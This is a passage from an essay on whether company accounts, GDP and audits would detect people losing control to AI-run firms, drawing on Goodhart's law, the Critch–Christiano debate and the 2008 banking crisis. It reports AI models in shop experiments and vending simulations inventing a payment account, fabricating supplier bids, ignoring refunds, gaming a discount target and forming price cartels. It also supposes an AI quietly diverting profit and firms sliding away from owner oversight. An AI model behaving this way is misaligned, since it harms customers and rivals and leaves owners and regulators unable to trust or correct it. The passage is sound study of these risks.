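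AI-run firms could also report profits without selling anything to a person. Suppose two of them each build a machine for 60 and sell it to the other for 100. (These numbers are also invented.) Each reports a profit of 40, because accountants treat the machine it bought as an asset and spread the price over the years of use. If one company owned both firms, it would have to cancel the two sales in its combined accounts, which would remove the total profit of 80. But nobody prepares combined accounts for separately owned firms that supply one another.

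These profits fade unless the firms keep expanding. If the firms repeated the trade every year and wrote off each machine over five years, starting the year after purchase, each would report profits of 40, then 20, then zero. In a web that paid no wages and sold nothing to outsiders, total profit would equal the growth in its stock of machines. Lasting profits would therefore require the same long investment boom that would appear in the GDP table.

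### What auditors certify

An auditor's opinion states that the yearly accounts give a fair picture, in all material respects, of what the company owned and owed, earned and spent, and how its cash moved, under a particular set of accounting rules. "Material" means large enough to sway someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors test samples of transactions and aim for reasonable assurance, not certainty. They do not certify that the company treats people well or that its owners could change its course.

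Harm to outsiders enters the accounts only if the company has to pay for it. A factory with sales of 100 and costs of 70 reports a profit of 30 even if it does 50 worth of damage to a river. If it will probably have to pay compensation and can estimate the amount, it must record the cost at once, and the profit becomes a loss of 20. Recording the harm therefore depends on courts and regulators making the company pay, and in Critch's story neither can.

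The accounts also leave out the reasons for decisions. They record that a firm bought a site for 40, but not whether it did so to serve customers or to keep a rival away. Managers give reasons in the written part of the report, which auditors check for contradictions with the figures, but they don't audit the reasoning. In version 1c of the production web story, regulators demand the reasons that the accounts leave out. An auditor can confirm that the company spent the money, but has no established test for whether the stated reason was the real one.

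Company reports show only part of an AI-run company's dependence on other AI-run firms. American and international rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, though not the customer's name. A company with ten AI-run customers, each providing 9%, would have no customer to disclose, even though AI-run firms provided 90% of its revenue. Even a company that named all its customers would not have to state whether people or AI made those customers' decisions.

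### Why a pursued figure can part from its purpose

Leaving something out of the accounts does no harm if it rises and falls with profit anyway. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it will. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal.

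In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. Investors who buy the most profitable firms get some good firms and some that were lucky. If luck and quality varied equally among firms and both followed a bell curve, a firm with profits 20 points above average would be expected to have quality only 10 points above average. Selecting for the proxy still improves the goal, though by less than it raises the proxy, and a statistician can correct for the difference.

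*Extremal* failures occur when pursuing a proxy leads to conditions where it no longer tracks the goal it stood for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in building AI systems that are part of the world they act on, warns that these failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system grows. Companies have so far earned their profits in economies where people did most of the work and the final buying, and a production web would operate far outside those conditions.

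*Causal* failures occur when someone changes the proxy directly and breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises a pupil's grade without teaching anything. A firm can do the same with its profit. If it buys servers for 120 and writes them off over four years, it records a cost of 30 a year. If it instead assumes they will last six years, it records 20 a year and reports 10 more in profit, although nothing in the data centre has changed.

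The *adversarial* variant involves someone else with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an AI-run firm that learned which records its auditors usually sampled could keep those in perfect order and neglect the others.

None of this establishes that pursuing profit would do harm rather than just stop helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pursuing a measure stops helping the goal and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which case occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. When such gaps are rare but not negligible, pushing the measure higher can work against the goal. Nobody knows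 how these gaps would be distributed in an AI-run economy.

### A proof that the harm can be unlimited

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify conditions under which pursuing an incomplete goal is certain to do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a goal that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes it.

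If the machine reaches a final state, every attribute left out of its goal will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, so it would not have finished.

That need not make the person worse off. A second theorem shows that the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, which usually means that each further gain is harder to achieve or worth less. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

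To see what both conditions do, suppose the value people in a region get is the sum of the goods they receive and the state of their land and water. An AI-run firm is judged only on goods. Each extra unit of goods damages the land more than the last, so that land = 10 − goods² / 10.

| Goods (measured) | Land and water (unmeasured) | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
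| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | -12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | -30 | -10 |

The measured figure improves in every row. The total also improves up to 5 units of goods, so someone who tested the proxy early would have good evidence that it worked. Beyond 5 units, following the same proxy makes the total worse.

If the land could never fall below 0, the firm would have to stop at 10 units of goods, and people would be no worse off than at the start. If each unit of goods always used up half a unit of land, the total would be 10 + goods / 2 and would rise for as long as production did. The theorem therefore does not cover every unmeasured attribute, and anyone who applies it to the economy has to argue that both conditions hold. The model also keeps the limits on resources fixed, while better technology could improve both goods and land for a time.

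Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to forbid the machine to change the omitted attributes. If the land in the example stood at 7.5 and the firm had to keep it there, the firm could raise goods only to 5, which is the best outcome in the table. This is hard to do when nobody can list everything that matters. The second is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals, adding whatever they currently care about most. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and if people can still revise its goal or switch it off. It therefore depends on people having control, which they lose in the production web.

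### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The American bank Wells Fargo pursued a poor proxy with entirely human staff. It regularly told investors how many of its products the average household used, and pressed branch employees to raise the number towards eight. When employees could not sell enough, they opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million over about two million accounts that staff might have opened without permission. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for such conduct. It later raised its estimate of possibly unauthorized accounts to 3.5 million.

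These accounts brought in only a few million dollars in fees, while the bank earned about $23 billion in 2015. Its auditor, KPMG, told US senators that it had known of improper sales practices but had not considered them significant for the financial statements. That was defensible in accounting terms, since almost all of the profit was real. But the number of products per household had become a poor guide to whether customers wanted those products.

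The misconduct came to light partly because employees talked to reporters. In 2013, nearly three years before the fines, the Los Angeles Times described the pressure on branch staff after interviewing current and former employees. A bank that replaced its branch staff with software would lose that source of warnings.

### If the owners are people, where does the harm enter?

People would own most AI-run firms at first, and they would presumably object to being ruined. Christiano raised this objection in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A firm whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, so the features Critch describes do not distinguish a harmful firm from a loyal one. Christiano asked when the loyal firm would use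 its resources against its owners, and why its AI chief executive would not simply explain to the board what was happening.

Critch replied that the boards give up control themselves. At first the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down and rivals overtake it, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that it will then follow the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Small departures from the directors' wishes then accumulate. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, although the comparison assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way.

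Christiano did not accept that such a system was nearly loyal. He saw keeping directors content with each decision while moving further from what they want as a central example of the failure that safety research tries to prevent. He also doubted that competition would force owners to abandon their own interests. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income while everyone else saved 99% would lose only about half their share of world wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a smaller loss, of about a third. A firm might therefore look after people and lose very little of its competitive position.

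This dispute is partly about words, but it is also about how much work the meetings would take, which someone could check. Another commenter suggested that Critch imagines a few days' work for one team, while Christiano may expect the meetings to become much harder as the systems grow more capable. If the meetings continued to take little work, boards would have little reason to drop them, and regulators could easily require them. If they came to take a great deal of work, both men would expect boards to be tempted to drop them. Company accounts don't help here, because when directors stop asking questions, the company saves money and profit rises slightly.

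Economists study similar situations as principal-agent problems. A principal, such as a shareholder, hires an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and has somewhat different interests. The agent can usually keep more than the minimum needed to get the work done, and economists call the excess an agency rent. Rents tend to grow when the work is complex and hard to monitor, and to shrink when agents compete for it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's scenario required far larger rents than this research suggests. Christiano answered that ordinary rents, collected on a vast amount of work, would be enough to cause relative disempowerment.

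A rent of this kind would be hard to find in a company report. Suppose a firm made a profit of 80 under human managers and an AI system could raise that to 120. The system delivers 100 and spends the other 20 on computing power for its own ends. The report shows an ordinary computing bill and a 25% rise in profit. Owners could notice the missing 20 by comparing the firm with its rivals, unless the rivals were run by similar systems that also diverted profits.

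The economic research gives only limited reassurance about large losses. Its models usually assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent are rare. Daniel Garrett, an economist who works on such models, pointed out that it is easy to model a case where the principal rewards a result without realising that the agent can achieve it in a harmful way. The modest rents in published models are therefore weak evidence about agents whose options their owners cannot foresee.

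Christiano's objection also covers only harm to a firm's owners. Suppose a firm can gain 90 in profit by doing 100 worth of damage to a region of a million people. If the residents own the firm equally, they lose 10 overall and have reason to forbid it. If only three residents own it, each gains 30 and bears a millionth of the damage. A perfectly loyal firm would refuse in the first case. In the second, it would do the damage while remaining under human control, because its three owners would want it to.

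Owners who cannot judge a firm's conduct have less power over it than their legal rights suggest. They can dismiss the chief executive, but they would have to decide using accounts that leave out the harm the firm does, the reasons for its decisions and any dependence on AI. If they sell their shares instead, the buyer will know no more than they do.

### Why cheap goods make a weak case in court

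People who do not own the firm could go to court instead. Critch's characters fail there because of how American competition (antitrust) law defines harm. Since the late 1970s, courts have mostly applied the consumer welfare standard, judging conduct by whether it hurts buyers through higher prices, lower output, worse quality or less innovation. A firm does not break the law just by being large or powerful.

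Low prices count against a firm mainly in cases of predatory pricing, which courts define narrowly. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Brooke Group*, a plaintiff must show that the firm sold below cost and was likely to recover its losses later by charging more. A case would therefore fail against an AI-run firm whose low prices reflected low costs, and also against one that sold at a loss to grow and never meant to raise its prices.

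Courts find it hard to believe that firms of that second kind exist because they assume that businesses seek profit. Francis (2025), in *Post-Profit Antitrust*, reports that a federal appeals court has held this assumption to be a principle of antitrust law, not a question of fact. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring to sell too cheaply, and the Supreme Court doubted that anyone would join a plan that made so little economic sense. Francis notes that the Japanese companies may have wanted growth for its own sake. He proposes letting plaintiffs prove that a firm pursues something other than profit, including scale, which would help in a case against a firm that simply maximised production. But he would still require the harm to result in pricing power, gained by weakening rivals' ability or incentive to compete, so a loss of human control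 while prices fall would not qualify.

Francis also imagines a chief executive, Discount Dave, who sincerely promises to keep prices low after a merger. Francis thinks courts should generally refuse to consider such promises, because an executive who makes one might be lying or mistaken, or might later change his mind or lose his job. The same doubts apply to low prices at an AI-run firm, whose software could change overnight.

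But antitrust is only one branch of law. A farmer whose well has run dry because of a neighbouring factory can sue without proving anything about prices, and governments can enforce environmental and safety rules against firms that sell cheaply. Critch's story makes legal action look more hopeless than the consumer welfare standard alone would justify. These other routes depend on a definite injury, though, and there might not be one during the good years of the production web.

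### Shops run by AI

The closest thing to direct evidence about AI-run firms comes from experiments with very small businesses. *Project Vend* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, let a model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop began as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

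The first phase lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better records of its costs and added a second AI system as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, one of its aims, but that figure alone would be misleading, because it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, and attributed the improvement more to simple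 procedures such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Sales improved, but the systems still misjudged the law. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. If it had succeeded, the shop's accounts would have shown only a small wage bill.

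Misconduct and high profits appeared together more often in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, built by Andon Labs, in which a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, with daily fees, late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. The score is the average over five runs, and the instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to make money. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. In a version where several models compete at the same location, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel.

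Later models repeated much of this. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a competitive test in which Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182. The model invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), its rival GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Claude model planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In a company report, this plan would appear as growing sales to another business. The model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

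A model's final balance is a poor guide to its conduct, and these results do not show that misconduct explains the profits. In the competitive version, GPT-5.5 made more money than Claude Opus 4.7 even though it refunded every customer with a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded none. GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels, though. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But at its highest setting it also used about five times as much text to reason, and it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which may explain the poor result. Andon Labs found the misconduct by reading what the models had written.

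These tests show very little about an industry. The simulated customers cannot organise a boycott, no regulator visits, and no owner loses anything if the model cheats. Vending machines also cannot supply one another with steel and electricity, so the tests leave out the loop at the centre of the production web. The real businesses have been tiny, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales. Most of the misconduct in the simulations was of a kind that existing law already covers. A cartel raises prices, so it would fail the consumer welfare standard that the production web's cheap goods would satisfy.

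### When activity grows faster than results

In ordinary firms, AI can already raise the figures managers watch much more than it raises what the firm delivers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by 30%. If both figures applied to the same programmers, they would produce fewer than half as many releases per unit of activity as before.

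The gap could have harmless explanations. Programmers may be writing more tests or trying more ideas before choosing one, and testing, approval and sales may not have sped up along with the coding. It is still a warning against judging an AI-run firm by how much work its systems do. Releases are also only a proxy for useful output, since a company can publish software that nobody needs.

Profit offers some protection here because customers pay for software, not coding activity, but that protection depends on customers being able to tell whether a product is useful to them. If the buyer were another AI-run firm whose owners judged it by how much software it used, the sale would add to the seller's profit and improve the buyer's figures even if the software helped no one.

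## What the failure of bank risk models before 2008 teaches

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks reported high profits, and their own models indicated that heavy losses were very unlikely. Shareholders, regulators and international bodies relied on both. The crisis is probably the best-documented recent case of skilled people misjudging a whole industry by its headline indicators. It also left a record of who noticed in time and which other figures would have helped those who didn't.

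### What value at risk measures

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period, with a stated probability. A bank whose one-day 99% VaR is $1 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. If daily gains and losses follow the bell curve, or normal distribution, and average about zero, the formula is:

one-day 99% VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × value of the portfolio

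Volatility, which traders call sigma, is the standard deviation of the daily returns. The 2.33 comes from the bell curve, where 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average.

A hypothetical $100 million portfolio has a daily volatility of 0.5% and a VaR of about $1.2 million. One day it loses $6 million, or 6%, which is 12 times the volatility, a "12-sigma" loss. If returns follow a bell curve, a loss at least that large should happen about once in 2 × 10³⁰ years. But if the true volatility is 2.5%, the same loss is 2.4 sigma, and one at least that large should happen about twice a year. The number of sigmas depends on the volatility estimate, which analysts usually base on the recent past.

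Even with the right volatility, VaR doesn't show how bad the worst days could be. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues raised this objection in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), which responded to proposed international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. They pointed out that an asset with a VaR of $1 million might have a largest possible loss of $1.1 million or $100 million. They also noted that losses should exceed a 99% VaR about 2.5 times a year, but regulators want banks to survive much rarer events.

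VaR can also hide a risk. Suppose a bank lends $1 million to a borrower who has a 0.7% chance of defaulting. The 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. With two such borrowers who default independently, the chance of at least one default is about 1.4%, so the VaR is $1 million. But if two departments each held one of the loans and the bank added up their VaR figures, the total would be zero instead of $1 million.

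Banks used these methods partly because they passed ordinary tests. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* examines a popular version of the bell-curve approach, using four years of prices for the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index. The method did well at the 95% level, where unusually large losses hardly affect the result, but underestimated risk at higher levels. It had a good reputation because people usually checked it at the 95% level.

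### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, the American bank Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculated how often such losses should occur if price moves followed a bell curve.

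| Daily loss of at least | Expected about once in |
|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 44 trading days |
| 3 sigma | 3 years |
| 4 sigma | 126 years |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years |
| 7 sigma | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

One such day is about as likely as winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. Dowd and colleagues left investors to decide whether the managers were incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

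They were too quick to dismiss the reply that real losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme days are much more common than on a bell curve. They thought that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. But on one fat-tailed curve that analysts often fit to share prices (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), a 25-sigma day comes about once in 300 years, and bad days tend to come in clusters. The bank then looks less unlucky, but accepting this reply means admitting that the bell curve was the wrong model.

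If a model makes a result practically impossible and it happens anyway, that is strong evidence against the model, however confident people were in it beforehand. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, illustrates this in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners excused the loss as a 10-sigma event, meaning one ten standard deviations from the average. Taleb questions whether the bell curve behind that description was right. Suppose someone had been 99.9999% sure that it was, and the only alternative was a model that gave such a loss one chance in 10,000. After the loss, the probability that the bell curve was right would be about one in 13 trillion.

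### How risky mortgages became AAA bonds

The main error with mortgages was in estimating how likely borrowers were to default at the same time. Banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them, and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided these claims into slices, called tranches, which took losses in a fixed order.

In an invented example, a pool holds 100 equal loans, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. Investors in the bottom tranche bear the first 10 defaults, and those in the middle tranche bear the next 10. Investors in the top tranche, which covers 80% of the pool, lose nothing unless more than 20 borrowers default. If each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting and they default independently, the chance of more than 20 defaults is about one in 50 million. A rating agency could then give the top tranche its highest grade, AAA, although no individual loan would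 deserve that grade.

But borrowers often default together, because house prices and jobs affect them all. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a housing slump, and each borrower's chance of default is 32% in a slump and 2% otherwise. Each borrower's overall chance of default is still 5%, and the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is only about 0.17. Yet the top tranche now loses money in almost every slump, so its chance of a loss is about one in ten.

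Bankers then repeated the procedure with the middle tranches of many pools, combining them into a new pool called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and selling most of it as AAA too. If borrowers default independently, a middle tranche in the illustration loses money about 1% of the time, and a hundred of them together look very safe. But in a nationwide slump, with about 32 defaults in each pool, every middle tranche loses its full value and the new AAA investors lose everything.

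The agencies estimated correlations largely from years in which American house prices had not fallen nationwide. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the commission the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis. A downgrade does not necessarily mean a loss. The top tranches of many ordinary mortgage pools repaid nearly everything in the end, but AAA tranches of CDOs did far worse.

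*The Contribution of the Financial Sector* (Haldane, Brennan and Madouros, 2010) compares holding a top tranche to selling insurance against a disaster. The seller earns a steady income that looks almost free of risk until the disaster happens. The part of the insurer AIG that sold this kind of protection reported operating income of $2.3 billion from 2003 to 2006, then lost around $40 billion in 2008.

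### Record output from a collapsing industry

In the last quarter of 2008, during the worst months of the crisis, share prices of the major global banks fell by about half. Haldane and his colleagues at the Bank of England found that, in the British national accounts for that quarter, the measured output of finance grew at its fastest pace on record, reaching 9% of the economy. The industry's gross profits rose by £5 billion, to £20 billion, also the largest quarterly increase on record.

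The explanation is how statisticians value services for which banks charge no fee. Banks fund much of their work by charging borrowers more interest than they pay depositors. Statisticians therefore compare each interest rate with a reference rate, which is meant to include as little compensation for risk as possible. If the reference rate is 4%, a £1,000 loan at 9% produces £50 of output a year, and a £1,000 deposit that pays 3% produces £10. Statisticians call this method financial intermediation services indirectly measured, or FISIM.

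In October 2008, banks expected more borrowers to default and charged higher interest to cover the losses. In the accounts, the wider margin counted as extra output, though banks were not doing more for their customers. If the rate on the £1,000 loan rose to 11%, for example, the recorded output would rise by 40%, to £70.

Statisticians could subtract the compensation for risk from banks' measured output. Haldane and colleagues give the example of a £100 loan to an A-rated borrower at 7%, when the safe rate is 5% and investors normally demand an extra 1% for that rating. The usual method records £2 of output, and the adjusted method records £1. In simulations for the euro area between 2003 and 2007, such an adjustment reduced this kind of output to about 60% of the official figure.

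But the adjustment is only as accurate as the estimate of risk. If the borrower deserved the lower BB rating, for which investors demand an extra 2%, the bank's judgement has added nothing, yet the adjusted method still records £1. Investors underestimated such risks for years before the crisis, so using market prices would have built their mistake into the statistics.

The effect on GDP as a whole was small. The Bank of England's *Measuring financial sector output and its contribution to UK GDP* concludes that the accounts probably overstated financial output before the crisis, but are unlikely to have overstated GDP growth by more than 0.1 percentage points a year as a result. Other firms bought many of these services as inputs, so most of the overstatement in finance was matched by an understatement elsewhere, as with the overpriced ore in the earlier illustration. The 2008 record was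 also in current prices. When British statisticians adjust for inflation, they hold interest margins fixed, so wider margins do not raise the result. The figures were therefore badly misleading about the banks but not about the economy as a whole.

The same error could occur with AI-run firms that sell mainly to households. If they raised prices because customers could no longer go elsewhere, their output in current prices would grow while people became more dependent on them.

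### Two ratios that moved apart

A bank's equity is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. Its leverage is its total assets divided by its equity. Before 2008, regulators in most countries relied on a more refined measure, the risk-weighted capital ratio. They multiplied the value of each asset by a weight that was lower for safer assets, then divided the bank's equity by the sum. In the invented example below, a bank doubles in size without raising any equity.

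| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average risk weight | 50% | 25% |
| Risk-weighted assets | 500 | 500 |
| Equity | 40 | 40 |
| **Risk-weighted capital ratio** | **8%** | **8%** |
| **Leverage** | **25 times** | **50 times** |
| Profit | 6 | 8 |
| **Return on equity** | **15%** | **20%** |

The bank looks more profitable and just as safe as before, even though it now earns less on each pound of assets and a 2% fall in their value would wipe out its equity. It used to take a 4% fall.

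Real banks did much the same. Between 1997 and 2008, British banks increased their leverage but kept their risk-weighted ratios roughly constant by choosing assets with lower weights. Haldane and colleagues attribute virtually all of the rise in major UK banks' return on equity during the 2000s to leverage, since the return on assets was flat or falling. Leverage in the United States and Britain rose from about 4 times equity early in the twentieth century to about 20 times at its end. At the peak of the boom, it averaged more than 50 times among major global banks, after adjustment for accounting differences and off-balance-sheet commitments. The banks with the highest leverage later reported the largest losses, which suggests that the risk weights did not capture all of the risk.

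This is a pattern among a fairly small group of banks, and leverage has its own faults as a measure. It counts a government bond and a risky mortgage the same way, so a bank that faced only a limit on leverage would have a reason to buy the mortgage. Managers can also manipulate it. A court-appointed examiner found that Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, had used an accounting device to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of a quarter so that it could report lower leverage.

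The two figures were most useful together. When leverage doubled and the risk-weighted ratio stayed the same, they implied that banks' assets had become about half as risky on average. A regulator could have asked what had made the assets so much safer. Similarly, an analyst of an AI-run economy could compare a sophisticated index of how much households benefit with a crude count, such as the quantity of food, housing and energy they buy. If the index rose steeply and the count did not change, the analyst would need to find out why.

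### What the IMF concluded from good figures

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had the job of warning governments about dangers to the world economy. Its *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006) calls the short-term outlook for financial stability "as good as it gets". According to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006), its executive directors agreed that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system "more resilient and stable".

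The same document contained good reasons for doubt, though they did not change its overall message. The directors noted that no severe downturn had fully tested the new markets and that they lacked the information to follow where the risks went. They said the main concern in housing was subprime mortgages, which are loans to less creditworthy borrowers.

Five years later, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) found that the IMF had given few clear warnings because of a culture that discouraged dissent, groupthink, and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. The IMF's management, many board members and most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 report were unconvinced by its claim about resilience, but the IMF published it anyway.

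Bank profits helped mislead the IMF. In 2007 its staff judged the major American financial institutions sound because they were profitable and well capitalised. The IMF also told Germany and Canada that their banks earned less than foreign banks, and encouraged more innovation. A senior official later admitted to the evaluators that the profits of American and British banks were one of the main warning signs the IMF had missed. Unusually high profits should have led someone to ask what risks the banks were taking to earn them.

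Better use of existing data might also have helped. Since 2001 the IMF had run a regular exercise to find vulnerable economies, but it covered only emerging markets. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich countries they were on the list. The IMF extended the exercise in 2009, and when it applied the new version to data available in 2006, the United States, Britain and Iceland were rated at high risk of a crisis. The designers already knew which countries had got into trouble, which weakens this evidence.

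### The people who warned

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave the most prominent early warning at a conference of central bankers in August 2005. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that the financial system was creating more risk even as it became better at spreading it. He used measures other than banks' profits or capital. American banks' earnings had become more volatile over twenty years. In several rich countries, banks' distance from default had stayed the same or fallen. Investors were paying less for each dollar of bank earnings, relative to other companies' earnings, which suggested that they saw banks as riskier.

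Donald Kohn, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, replied at the same conference in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005). He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, named after the Federal Reserve's chairman. The doctrine put considerable trust in private interest and technological change. The IMF's evaluators found that the IMF did not follow up on Rajan's concerns either, although he was its chief economist.

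Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Rajan thought the probability of a catastrophic meltdown was still small, and he said nobody would know whether his worries were serious until something tested the system. The IMF warned more loudly that large trade imbalances could make the dollar fall sharply, but in the crisis investors bought dollars for safety. A minister in 2006 who wanted to act on expert warnings would have had to choose between Rajan's warning and the IMF's louder one, which turned out to be wrong.

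### Lessons for an economy of AI-run firms

The first lesson is that a calm period can increase risk while making it look smaller. As Rajan wrote, "The absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk". Daníelsson and colleagues observed that regulators required at least one year of data for VaR models and that banks rarely used more. Suppose a bank limits its VaR to $1.2 million. With volatility at 0.5%, it can hold about $100 million of shares. After a quiet year, measured volatility drops to 0.25% and the same limit allows $200 million. The bank would then lose twice as much from the same fall in prices.

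For AI-run firms, the calm period would be the years when they still need human customers, workers and permits. People can punish firms during those years, so good conduct then is only weak evidence of how firms in a production web would behave once they no longer need people. A long record would be more convincing if it included industries where people had already lost most of their leverage.

Shared models cause a second problem, because they lead many firms to make the same trades at the same time. Daníelsson and colleagues describe how banks, hedge funds and companies borrowed cheaply in yen and bought dollars in the late 1990s. When the dollar weakened in 1998, they all had reason to sell at once, and in October it fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. A forecast of market risk, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts if enough traders act on it. In the example above,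 a rise in volatility to 2.5% would cut the permitted holding to $20 million, so the bank would have to sell shares worth up to $180 million while others with similar models were selling too.

A thousand AI-run firms could be equally uniform if most of them used the same few models. A regulator who assumed that they would fail independently would repeat the rating agencies' mistake about pooled mortgages. Using models from different developers might not be enough to make their failures independent, since both Claude and GPT models took part in price cartels in the vending simulations described earlier.

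Rules based on a measure also change behaviour, often in ways that spoil the measure. In their 2001 warning, Charles Goodhart (of Goodhart's law) and six co-authors pointed out that a bank can legally use options to move its risk past the 1% mark, where it no longer affects VaR. For example, a trader might sell insurance with a 0.5% chance of paying out on any day. This adds to the bank's income but may add nothing to its VaR, however large the payout. Similarly, if a government limited the share of decisions that a firm could leave to AI, managers might approve the software's choices without reading them. The recorded share would then fall without people gaining any control.

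Finally, many people had financial or professional reasons not to look for hidden risks. Rajan explained that fund managers gained more from high returns than they lost from poor ones, because investors moved money into successful funds faster than they left bad ones. Managers could do well by taking risks that rarely showed, especially if their rivals took the same ones. A manager who failed along with everyone else could blame the crash and find another job. Rating agencies earned fees from the firms whose bonds they rated. Boards and governments would have similar reasons not to question AI-run firms that brought in rising profits and tax revenue.

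Rajan suggested making managers keep some of their pay, perhaps 10%, in the assets they manage until a year after they leave. This could discourage risks that lead to losses within a few years. It would do much less about drift, because executives could hand over control, collect their money and retire long before anyone suffered.

### Where the comparison breaks

The banks' losses became impossible to miss. Borrowers stopped paying, banks could not raise money, and in the last quarter of 2008 world GDP fell at an annual rate of about 6%. Anyone with a bank's records could also check its VaR forecasts against its actual losses every day. If losses exceeded the 99% figure on 20 days in a year instead of two or three, the model was wrong. Nobody has an equivalent test for drift away from human control. A country could lose control of its AI-run firms without a single missed payment, while GDP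 and profits rose, so people might never have to admit that the figures had misled them.

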